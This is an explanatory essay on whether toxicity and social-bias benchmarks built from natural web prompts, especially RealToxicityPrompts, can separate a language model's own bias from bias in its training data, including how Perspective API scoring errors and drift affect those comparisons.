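# Web Text in Fairness Benchmarks: Can Natural Prompts Separate Model Bias from Data Bias?

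## What it means for a bias to come from the data or from the model

Language models are programs that continue text. Researchers often test them for social bias by supplying the first half of a sentence and scoring the second half that the model produces. Suppose the first half is an innocuous opening about a politician, taken from a web page, and both the model and the page's author finish it with an insult. The model will receive a worse score, but it may only have reproduced what people on the web tend to write after such openings. Researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether this happened.

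For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cut 100,000 sentences of web text in half, kept the human endings, and had five models write their own. Some of those models had learned from similar web pages. A bad score on such a test could come from the model's training text, something the model added, or a fault in the test.

### Why a well-fitted model copies its text

A language model's first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word of a huge text collection. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A model fresh from this stage is a base model. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text $x$ with symbols $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ as a product of next-symbol predictions:

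$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the words that actually came next. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

Suppose "The mechanic said that" occurs 100 times in the training text with a gendered pronoun next, and the pronoun is "he" 70 times. A model that gives "he" the probability $q$ and "she" the rest has an average penalty of $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. The penalty is lowest at $q=0.7$, where it is about 0.61. For an even-handed model with $q=0.5$, it is 0.69. Pretraining uses only this penalty, so it moves the model toward the 70/30 split, just as it would for a regularity of English grammar, even though this regularity comes from who gets to be a mechanic.

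A model that fitted its text perfectly would have all of the text's skews and none of its own. Real models do not fit perfectly. Radford and colleagues reported that every size of GPT-2 underfitted its training text. More training also does not change the fact that most openings of a dozen words occur once in a collection or not at all. The model has to apply what it learned from similar openings, and no person decides which openings count as similar. It can therefore take an association that the text supports in one setting and apply it in another where the text does not support it.

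Data bias is a skew in how the training text represents or describes groups of people. Model bias is the part of a measured skew that the training text for comparable inputs does not explain. Bias amplification is the amount by which a skew in the model's output exceeds the same skew in its training data. Because this definition of model bias subtracts the data's share from the measured skew, any error in estimating that share carries over into the estimate of model bias.

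### Where test prompts come from

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts fairness tests by where their sentences come from. It describes three groups, plus a newer one that language models help to write.

Template prompts are sentence frames with a slot, such as "The [occupation] said that". The researcher changes only the word in the slot, so any change in the output must come from that word. However, the language is narrow and artificial, and the result can depend on the frame. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's model Gopher, tested whether measured gender bias changed when "The [occupation] was a [gender]" became "The [occupation] is a [gender]". It found that the choice of template and gender words could change the result.

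Crowdworkers, who are paid by the task, can write the sentences instead. CrowS-Pairs, a well-known test of this kind, consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. Crowdworkers provide stereotypes that people recognise, in more varied language than a template allows. However, the quality is uneven, and the writers' backgrounds influence which stereotypes are included.

Natural prompts are the openings of sentences or passages that people wrote for other purposes on Wikipedia, Reddit or elsewhere on the web. They are as varied as real usage, but Zhang and colleagues point out that natural text may already contain social biases, which makes it hard to tell whether a measured bias comes from the model or from the underlying data.

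The survey's comparison is correct but omits an advantage of natural prompts. A template may never occur in the training text, so there may be no record of what people write after it. A natural prompt has at least one human continuation, the text its author wrote, and often comes from a collection with many similar openings. Contamination from the training text makes the score hard to interpret, but it also lets researchers compare the model's output with what people wrote.

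### How Reddit users came to choose the text

Many natural prompts, and much early training text, trace back to how OpenAI chose web pages for GPT-2. OpenAI wanted pages of decent quality without paying people to read them, so it relied on Reddit, a discussion site whose members post links and vote them up or down. A post's karma is the resulting score. Radford and colleagues collected every outbound link with at least 3 karma, which they took as a rough sign that other users had found the page "interesting, educational, or just funny". They extracted the text from 45 million links, dropped links created after December 2017, and removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text.

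OpenAI did not release WebText, so outside researchers built a replica, OpenWebText. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019), they took links from a public archive of Reddit posts, using the same 3-karma threshold as WebText, and downloaded the pages. They then removed text that was not in English, near-duplicates and documents of fewer than 128 tokens, which left 8,013,769 documents. The replica closely matches WebText in size and method, but Gehman and colleagues found an overlap in content of only about 29 per cent. A count made in OpenWebText is therefore only a rough estimate of what was in GPT-2's training data.

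The karma rule favours language that Reddit's voters preferred, and those voters were few and unrepresentative. Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (2016), a survey from shortly before OpenAI's cut-off, found that 4 per cent of American adults used Reddit. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites the same research to report that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found that Reddit use has since grown to 26 per cent of adults and that its users still lean male, young and college-educated.

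But the voters did not write the pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined OpenWebText and found that 1 per cent of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75 per cent of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* came first with about 1.5 per cent each, followed by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. So the typical sentence in this Reddit-derived corpus is a British or American journalist's, on a subject that young men on Reddit thought worth a vote. (A collection of Reddit comments is also Reddit-derived, and reads quite differently.)

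The same preference passed into later models. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger web crawl with a classifier trained to recognise text resembling WebText, Wikipedia and books. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that filter and ran it on articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Papers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher quality scores. Opinion pieces entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points above those about food. These preferences could have entered the training text without anyone at OpenAI intending them to.

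### The comparison that would answer the question

Let $P$ be a set of prompts, and choose a way of scoring what follows them. The score might be 1 if the next pronoun is "she" and 0 if it is "he". It might be a toxicity score, an automatic classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that readers would find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Write $M(P)$ for the skew in the model's continuations of the prompts in $P$, and $D(P)$ for the same skew in the training text after contexts like those in $P$. The model's own contribution is then

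$$M(P)-D(P).$$

In practice a researcher rarely has $D(P)$. What is available is a count over some other set of contexts, $Q$, and a scorer that makes mistakes. If $e_M$ and $e_D$ are the scorer's average errors on model text and on training text, the difference that comes out of the measurement is

$$\underbrace{M(P)-D(P)}_{\text{wanted}}+\underbrace{D(P)-D(Q)}_{\text{contexts differ}}+\underbrace{e_M-e_D}_{\text{scorer errs unequally}}.$$

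Only the first part concerns the model. A matched comparison is designed to remove the other two by conditioning model output and training text on the same kind of input and scoring them in the same way. The scorer can be inaccurate, as long as it is wrong by the same amount for both.

Toxicity classifiers may be less reliable on machine text than on human text. Gehman and colleagues checked their classifier against their own judgments on 100 web documents and 100 passages from GPT-2. Agreement was 88 per cent on the human text and 80 per cent on the machine text, and the correlation with the classifier's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. With samples this small, chance could explain the gap in agreement, though it is harder to explain the drop in correlation that way. The check does not show whether the classifier tends to score text too high or too low.

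The best-known formula for amplification comes from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied programs that label the activities and people in photographs. For an activity or object $o$ and a gender $g$ in the set $G$, they count how often the two appear together, $c(o,g)$, and define a bias score:

$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'\in G}c(o,g')}$$

With two genders, a score above one half means that $o$ leans towards $g$. Let $b^*$ be the score in the training set and $\tilde b$ the score in the model's predictions on new images. Mean bias amplification over the set $O$ of activities or objects is

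$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o\,:\,b^*(o,g)>1/|G|}\left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right].$$

In the training set, 33 per cent of cooking images had a man as the cook, compared with 16 per cent in the model's predictions. The bias towards women therefore grew from roughly two thirds to 84 per cent. If training images and new images come from the same distribution, as the method assumes, this increase comes from the model.

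In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found several faults in this measure. One is that it ignores how common each group is overall. In the photo collection COCO, men appear in 56 per cent of the images with ovens, so the measure treats ovens as associated with men. But COCO has about two and a half times as many men as women, so 56 per cent is lower than chance would predict. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

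Their replacement first asks whether a group $a$ and a task $t$ occur together more often than independence would imply. If they do, $y_{at}=1$, and otherwise $y_{at}=0$. With $A$ for the group, $T$ for the task and hats for predictions, the measure is

$$\mathrm{BiasAmp}_{\to}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A||\mathcal T|}\sum_{a,t}\left[y_{at}\Delta_{at}-(1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\right].$$

Here $\Delta_{at}$ takes one of two forms:

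$$\begin{aligned}A\to T:\quad&\Delta_{at}=P(\hat T_t{=}1\mid A_a{=}1)-P(T_t{=}1\mid A_a{=}1)\\ T\to A:\quad&\Delta_{at}=P(\hat A_a{=}1\mid T_t{=}1)-P(A_a{=}1\mid T_t{=}1)\end{aligned}$$

The two directions correspond to different prompts. "The nurse said that" supplies the occupation and leaves the gender open ($T\to A$), while "She worked as a" does the reverse ($A\to T$). A model can amplify bias in one direction but not the other.

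Neither formula can be applied to text without further choices. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that the measure of Zhao and colleagues works only on individual words and would need to be extended for general use. Half a sentence also has no correct ending, unlike a photograph of a cook, which has a correct label. Researchers therefore have to decide which training sentences to use as the baseline.

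### One output, three verdicts

When a hypothetical model continues "The nurse said that" with a pronoun for the nurse, it uses "she" 80 per cent of the time. Its training text contains 1,000 sentences with the word "nurse" and either "he" or "she". A researcher can count all of them or only some.

| Training sentences counted | With "she" | Share | What the model's 80% looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
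| Any with "nurse" and "he" or "she" | 700 of 1,000 | 70% | Amplification by 10 points |
| Those whose pronoun refers to the nurse | 160 of 200 | 80% | Faithful copying |
| Those that begin "The nurse said that" and go on with a pronoun for the nurse | 18 of 20 | 90% | Reduction by 10 points |

The first row is a co-occurrence count, which measures how often words appear near each other. It is easy to compute, but it includes sentences like "He thanked the nurse", where the pronoun refers to a patient. The last row matches the prompt best, but 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true share of about 70 to 97 per cent, a range that includes the figures in all three rows. Matching the prompt more closely leaves fewer examples, so choosing how closely to match always requires judgment.

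Measured amplification in real models also depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of the language model BERT fill in pronouns for a list of occupations, then compared one set of outputs with several baselines. Amplification was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 (with an uncertainty of 0.031) against counts from Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training text, and minus 0.125 against American labour statistics. Only the Wikipedia figure helps show whether the bias comes from the data or the model. The labour statistics describe who does which job, and a model can differ from them just by copying text that differs from them. The baseline also matters for image generation. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) uses an amplification formula that is specific to the prompt and to the subset of training examples.

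### Where a measured skew can arise

$M(P)-D(P)$, even when somebody measures it perfectly, lumps together everything that happens between the training text and the score. The candidates are these:

1. The training text. This covers both what people wrote and which of it the collection rule let in.
2. Learning and model size. It is tempting to assume that learning always exaggerates. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) found that the internal representations of GPT-2 Medium amplified gender bias, while the text it generated without a prompt was marginally *less* biased than its training data. Nor did *Scaling Language Models* find any consistent link between size and gender bias.
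3. The random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes a model's starting values and the order of its training data. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared ten models that differed only in seed. Overall scores on CrowS-Pairs varied by 3.94 percentage points, but scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19.44.
4. Decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into words. If the invented model above gives "he" a probability of 0.7 after "The mechanic said that", a program that always takes the likeliest pronoun will print "he" every time. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, a common way of making output more predictable, it will print "he" about 84 per cent of the time. The model has learned the data exactly in both cases.
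5. Post-training, the later training on instructions and preferences that turns a base model into an assistant.
6. Prompt wording, as with "was" and "is".
7. The scorer.

Decoding deserves more scrutiny as a possible source of bias than it usually gets. Wang and Russakovsky found a similar problem in work on images, where Zhao and colleagues' model predicted "man" in 75.6 per cent of images when the true share was 71.2 per cent. Adjusting the threshold for that prediction, without retraining the model, cut measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001.

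### What depends on the answer

Each of these sources of bias needs a different fix. If the bias comes from the training text, a developer can filter it, rebalance it or add to it. Those changes don't help much if the sampler turns a mild preference into a consistent choice, and if the bias comes from the scorer, the test needs fixing. A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering web text by toxicity score could remove writing by African American authors, because such classifiers overrate the toxicity of African American English.

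Recent studies differ on where to intervene to reduce bias. Yahia and colleagues examined more than 780 training checkpoints and found that stereotyped preferences appear very early in pretraining and then stay roughly level. They conclude that effective remedies belong in pretraining. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), by contrast, traces geopolitical bias to post-training and disputes the assumption that a remedy must operate on the data.

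Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, offer a way to see how both could hold. They had successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 write stories about workers of unstated gender. After the first stage of post-training the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model, and after the last stage 3.14 times. The example conversations used in the first stage had only a 7.7 per cent surplus of female words, too little to explain the shift, and in most of the 15 occupations they leaned male. Yet the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted underneath. Post-training can apparently move the overall level of a skew while leaving intact the pattern that pretraining put there, and a test may pick up one or the other. (The base model needed a differently worded prompt, so part of the first jump may be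 prompt wording. The later rise, between versions with the same prompts, cannot be.)

Some critics would say it doesn't matter whether a bias comes from the data or the model, because developers choose the training data. If a model learns to insult people from its training text, the developer chose that text, or chose the karma rule used to select it, and is as responsible as if the insult had come from some quirk of learning. Bender and colleagues argue in this spirit that developers should put serious resources into curating and documenting training data, and should decide what to include instead of collecting at scale and filtering afterwards.

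The objection seems correct as a claim about responsibility, and "the model only reflects its data" is a poor excuse. Wang and Russakovsky concede a related point about their own measure, that a model with no amplification can still be unfair because the training data it matches may be unjust. The split is still useful, because a developer who accepts full responsibility for the insult has to choose between changing the web pages, the post-training and the sampler, and $M(P)-D(P)$ is evidence about which to change.

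## RealToxicityPrompts: prompts cut from a copy of GPT-2's training text

RealToxicityPrompts keeps the original human ending of each prompt, which is part of what a matched comparison between GPT-2's endings and human ones needs. The sentences come from OpenWebText, the public replica of GPT-2's training corpus, and Gehman and colleagues also measured how much toxic text the replica and the original contain. However, subtracting the toxicity of the human endings from that of GPT-2's endings in the dataset as it stands gives a badly wrong estimate of the model's own contribution, because of how the sentences were selected.

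### Making the prompts

Gehman and colleagues split OpenWebText into sentences and dropped those shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024. They scored the rest for toxicity with Perspective API, a free online classifier run by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Few sentences on the web score that high, so a random sample would have contained few toxic ones. They instead drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal score bands, from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1.

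They then removed non-English text and split each sentence in half by word count. The first half became the prompt and the second half the human continuation, each averaging about 12 tokens. They scored the halves separately for toxicity and counted 77,272 non-toxic prompts and 21,744 toxic ones. Half of the full sentences were toxic, so many of the non-toxic prompts must be harmless openings of toxic sentences.

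### Five models and 25 tries

The five models were GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on some 7,000 books; the smallest GPT-2, trained on WebText; GPT-3, trained on a mix that included an expanded WebText; CTRL, trained on several collections, including OpenWebText and Wikipedia; and CTRL-WIKI, which is CTRL with a different setting. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt.

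The paper reports two numbers. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. The last column of the table is derived from the toxicity probability and is not in the paper.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Lowest possible average rate per try, non-toxic prompts |
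|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 3.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 2.7% |
| CTRL | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 2.7% |
| CTRL-WIKI | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 2.3% |

A toxicity probability of 0.48 is easy to misread as "GPT-2 turns toxic about half the time". Suppose every non-toxic prompt carries the same chance $p$ of a toxic continuation on each try. Then

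$$1-(1-p)^{25}=0.48,\qquad p=1-0.52^{1/25}\approx 0.026.$$

So 0.48 could mean that about one continuation in 39 (2.6 per cent) is toxic. If some prompts are more likely than others to produce toxic text, the average rate must be higher, because a prompt that produces ten toxic continuations counts no more than a prompt that produces one. Suppose half the prompts have a 10 per cent chance per try and the other half 0.13 per cent. The toxicity probability is again 0.48, but the average rate per try is 5.1 per cent. In the most extreme case, 48 per cent of prompts produce toxic text every time and the rest never do, so the average rate is 48 per cent. The published figure is consistent with any average rate from about 2.6 to 48 per cent.

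Counting only the worst of 25 continuations is reasonable for someone deciding whether to release a product that will answer millions of prompts. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, notes that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be a serious problem for an application. But the worst of 25 is the wrong number for a comparison with training text, because each prompt has only one human ending.

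### How much toxic text the corpora contain

Gehman and colleagues also scored whole documents. By their threshold, 2.1 per cent of OpenWebText and 4.3 per cent of WebText was toxic. They cite an earlier estimate that 0.1 to 3 per cent of online content is abusive, and suggest that the corpora merely reflect what is on the web. But WebText's share is above that range, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit forums.

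Which corpus looks worse depends on which Perspective score is used. The tool also rates text for threats, insults and several other attributes. OpenWebText had more documents flagged as threats than WebText (5.5 per cent against 4.2) and slightly more flagged as attacks on identity (5.5 against 5.0).

OpenWebText keeps the address of each page, so the researchers could look up where on Reddit people had posted it. At least 212,000 documents, about 3 per cent, had appeared on subreddits that Reddit had banned or had quarantined by restricting access. WebText has no addresses, so they could trace only the documents that also occur in OpenWebText, which make up about 29 per cent of WebText, or at least 2.3 million documents. At least 63,000 of these had appeared on banned or quarantined subreddits, including 40,000 on the quarantined The_Donald and 4,000 on the banned WhiteRights. At least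 272,000 came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability.

All of these figures are minimums. They also show only how pages reached the corpus, and a member of The_Donald could link to an ordinary newspaper article. Still, as a group, pages linked from banned and quarantined subreddits were more toxic than the rest.

GPT-2 clearly had toxic text to learn from. But $D(P)$ concerns the text that follows openings like those in the test, and a toxicity rate for whole documents doesn't measure that.

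A corpus-wide rate comes close to the right baseline only when the model writes without a prompt. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2's toxicity probability in this setting was 0.33. Every try starts from the same empty context, so the formula for identical prompts applies and gives a rate of about 1.6 per cent per try. Of GPT-2's training documents, 4.3 per cent were toxic. The comparison is rough because a try is twenty tokens long and the training figure is for whole documents, but it gives no sign that GPT-2 exaggerates the toxicity of its training text. Similarly, *Scaling Language Models* reports that Gopher's unprompted output was slightly less toxic than its training data.

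### Training GPT-2 further on clean and on toxic text

An audit can show that a corpus contains toxic text, but not whether that text affected the model. To test this, Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 OpenWebText documents from the least toxic 2 per cent of the corpus and, in a separate run, on about 150,000 from the most toxic 2 per cent. The two sets had average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.59, and neither shared any documents with the benchmark.

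| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further training on least toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Further training on most toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Further training on random documents, labelled | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The figures are toxicity probabilities. For the last row, the researchers put a label before each document marking it toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic label before every test prompt. They meant this as a detoxification method, and it was a weak one. It also serves as a rough control, because it shows that more training on ordinary OpenWebText pages hardly changes the score. The large changes in the other two rows must therefore come mostly from the documents' content.

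The model's design, its size, the test prompts, the sampling and the classifier all stayed the same. The extra training only slightly raised the model's perplexity on held-out web text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, from 18.0 to about 18.6 with the clean documents and 18.5 with the toxic ones. This is good evidence that training text has a large causal effect on the score.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about how much of the original 0.48 came from WebText. It used the extremes of the corpus, and the model trained on them last, for three passes. The least toxic documents probably also differ in subject from the most toxic, so a model may score better partly because it writes more about software and less about politics. Perspective also both selected the documents and scored the output, so if it wrongly treats a harmless word as toxic, removing that word from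 the training text will look like an improvement.

The clean version still scored 0.23. One explanation is that GPT-2 had not forgotten its earlier training, which Gehman and colleagues raise as a possibility. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, ruled that explanation out for their own models by training from scratch. Their standard model, with 1.4 billion parameters, learned from C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web, and had a toxicity probability of 0.44 on non-toxic prompts. They then trained the same design on versions of C4 without documents above a given Perspective score:

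| Documents kept | Share of C4 | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.44 |
| Score up to 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 |
| Score up to 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 |
| Score up to 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 |

Even the last model, which was trained on no document scoring above 0.05, produced text that Perspective scored as toxic for about one harmless prompt in six. A failure to forget toxic documents cannot be the reason, since the model was never trained on any. Either the model builds toxic sentences out of material from non-toxic documents, or the prompts lead it to toxic text, or the classifier is wrong. Welbl and colleagues had people read the outputs and found that the classifier was wrong about most of the high-scoring ones.

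### Human endings as a baseline

The human continuations are the obvious candidate for $D(P)$. *GLaM* used them that way, plotting the toxicity of human and model continuations against the toxicity of the prompt. The model's continuations became more toxic as the prompts did. The human continuations were relatively toxic even after harmless prompts, and became slightly less so as the prompts became more toxic.

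The high starting point comes from the sampling, as *GLaM* points out, so this pattern is weak evidence that people are often vile after a polite opening and calm down after a vile one. Half of the 100,000 sentences were toxic, but only 21,744 prompts were. At least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, therefore opened sentences that scored as toxic, even if every toxic prompt came from a toxic sentence and every sentence missing from the paper's count was toxic. In most of these sentences the toxic part is presumably the human ending, and those endings are in the dataset because they made the sentence toxic, whereas GPT-2's endings were not selected in this way.

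The downward slope is at least partly an artefact too. A sentence with a harmless opening could reach the upper bands only if the rest of it was toxic, while a sentence with a toxic opening could reach them whatever its ending. This selection produces a negative correlation by itself. *GLaM* instead attributes the slope to toxicity tending to sit in one part of a sentence, and Gehman and colleagues interpret the slight negative correlation between prompt and ending (−0.08) in the same way. In ordinary web text the correlation could well be positive, with insults following insults, and the model's rising line would then accurately reproduce that pattern.

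Oversampling rare cases is normal in surveys, and the cure is to weight each case by how common it really is. Let $\pi_b$ be the share of all OpenWebText sentences that fall in band $b$. Among the benchmark's sentences in that band, let $m_b$ be the share with a non-toxic prompt and $h_b$ the share with a non-toxic prompt *and* a toxic human ending. The human baseline for non-toxic prompts is then

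$$D(P)=\frac{\sum_b \pi_b h_b}{\sum_b \pi_b m_b}.$$

How much this matters is easiest to see with two bands, toxic and non-toxic. Suppose that 2 per cent of OpenWebText sentences are toxic, a figure borrowed from the audit of documents. About 56 per cent of the benchmark's toxic sentences have harmless openings, by the same count as before. Suppose all of these have toxic endings and that the non-toxic sentences are harmless in both halves. Without weights, the human rate is about 35 per cent. With weights it is

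$$\frac{0.02\times 0.56}{0.02\times 0.56+0.98}\approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 per cent. GPT-2's rate of at least 2.6 per cent per try is far below the first figure if it is near that minimum, and more than double the second. One baseline could make GPT-2 look much better than its data and the other makes it look worse.

The second comparison isn't fair either, because GPT-2's rate needs the same weights. The benchmark contains more openings that originally led to an insult than natural text does, and some of them make an insult more likely in a model's continuation too. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five models produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of an expression like "full of". Giving such openings their natural weight would lower GPT-2's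 rate, but it is unclear whether the result would be above or below the human rate.

A researcher can compute the sum because Gehman and colleagues released scores for passages throughout OpenWebText as well as the models' continuations. These data are enough to estimate $\pi_b$ and to calculate the share of the 25 continuations that are toxic, which is the right quantity to compare with a single human ending.

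Three mismatches would remain. First, OpenWebText only approximates GPT-2's training data, though it is part of CTRL's. Second, some of the prompts probably come from pages that GPT-2 saw in training, and reciting a memorised ending is different from making one up. Third, the human endings stop at the end of the sentence, while the models wrote until they reached a limit of 20 tokens. Welbl and colleagues note that this limit can cut a word short and leave a fragment that looks like a swear word. *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a Chinese and English language model, reports that Perspective's scores seem to rise with text length, so it scores only the first complete sentence of each continuation.

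### What the differences between models can show

GPT-1 did worst, at 0.60, although it learned from books and not from web pages that Reddit users liked. Copying from the web therefore can't fully explain a high score. The books may explain GPT-1's, because Gehman and colleagues scored 100,000 sentences from the collection and found 9.1 per cent of them toxic. Their examples, a character screaming abuse and a narrator describing a rapist's look, are what one would expect from fiction. The 9.1 per cent can't be compared directly with WebText's 4.3 per cent, because it counts sentences while WebText's figure counts documents, and a long article with one foul sentence can have a low score overall.

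A more serious mistake is to treat CTRL-WIKI as a separately trained model. It is the same model as CTRL, used with a different control code. During training, CTRL's developers put a code before each example to mark which collection it came from, so that a user could later supply a code to ask for text in the style of that collection. The result called CTRL uses the code for web links, and CTRL-WIKI uses the code for Wikipedia. In one passage, RealToxicityPrompts nevertheless says that CTRL-WIKI "was trained on just Wikipedia", and describes as surprising how close its score is to the others.

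CTRL was trained on OpenWebText, the corpus from which the prompts came, so its toxic output after 44 per cent of harmless prompts doesn't rule out the data as the source. The same result would be striking evidence against the data if the model had been trained only on an encyclopedia. The result does show how much the immediate context matters. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia code made CTRL's output clearly less toxic than that of the other models, but a dozen words of web text after the code removed most of that advantage.

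Results from a model trained on C4, which is in fact cleaner than WebText, support the same point. At the 0.5 threshold, toxic documents make up 0.6 per cent of C4, about a seventh of WebText's rate. Without a prompt, the C4 model of Welbl and colleagues had a toxicity probability of 0.16, against GPT-2's 0.33. On non-toxic prompts the scores were closer, at 0.44 and 0.48. The two models also differ in size and design, so the data may not explain all of either gap. It still seems that the unprompted score depends more on the general level of toxicity in a corpus, and that prompts chosen from toxic sentences partly hide such differences.

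The original paper compares separately trained models that learned from the same data only once, in an appendix. Gehman and colleagues compare the two smallest GPT-2 models, which OpenAI trained on WebText. On non-toxic prompts, both had a toxicity probability of 0.47. Without a prompt, the larger model scored 0.45 and the smaller 0.33. Gehman and colleagues describe the effect of size as minor, which is right for the prompted score. But the unprompted gap is as wide as some of the gaps they attribute to training data, and these two models had the same data. A single pair of models cannot show whether the gap comes from size or from random variation between training runs.

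*Scaling Language Models* tested more model sizes and found no rise in unprompted toxicity with size. With prompts from the benchmark, larger models matched the prompt's tone more closely, up to about 7 billion parameters, so they became more toxic after toxic prompts. That trend disappeared when the researchers added instructions to be respectful and polite before the prompts and rephrased the prompts as questions. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in the same manner. A higher toxicity score after a toxic prompt may therefore mean that the model has learned its data better, rather than amplified the toxicity in it.

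### Errors and changes in Perspective

All of these results depend on Perspective, a classifier whose scores correlated less closely with the researchers' own judgments on GPT-2's text (0.65) than on web text (0.83). Jigsaw trained Perspective on reader comments, and Welbl and colleagues point out that scoring a language model's text is outside its intended use.

Some of the errors occur in text that mentions minorities. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw's own early tests found that Perspective gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. In the benchmark, texts that more closely resemble African American English tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.16 for prompts and 0.21 for human endings.

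A language model can make this error more common. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was more likely to mention a minority group if the prompt had done so, and that this correlation was stronger for minority groups (0.13) than for majority groups (0.08). If GPT-2 continues a harmless prompt about a gay man with harmless text that repeats the word "gay", Perspective may flag the continuation, and the benchmark will then record it as toxic degeneration.

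Perspective's high scores also become less reliable as models are detoxified. Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective with human raters on outputs that it scored above 0.75. The stronger the detoxification, the fewer of these outputs the raters found toxic, until most of the high scores were false alarms. Among outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay". Human raters also found that filtering made the models less toxic on average, but most of the remaining high scores were Perspective's mistakes, and a researcher who took them for model bias would be blaming the model for Perspective's errors. Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text, especially text about or by marginalised groups.

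Researchers also disagree about what a score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw did so on a set of texts of which half were toxic. If they are right, 0.5 means "as likely toxic as not" only in such a mix. In a corpus where 2 per cent of texts are toxic, Bayes' rule gives a text scoring 0.5 a 2 per cent chance of being toxic, and a text scoring 0.9 about a 16 per cent chance. Many of the documents that the audit counted as toxic could then be false alarms, and the 2.1 and 4.3 per cent figures are better for comparing corpora than for estimating how much toxic text they contain. Even the comparison is a little doubtful, because Perspective read only the first 501 characters of each input, according to work that Hartmann and colleagues cite. A long document's score would then depend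 only on its opening, unless somebody had submitted it in pieces.

Jigsaw also kept retraining the classifier, often without telling anyone. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, put the benchmark through Perspective again in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The four bands, which had held 25,000 sentences each, now looked like this:

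| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Some of the old scores were clearly wrong. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a prompt that begins by defining arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The new version also flagged some slurs that the old one had missed, but only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic, while roughly 10,000 moved the other way. So the classifier was wrong about a fair part of the text that the benchmark labeled toxic in 2020, both human-written and model-generated. The average score of the human-written endings fell from 0.38 to 0.28, although the text was the same.

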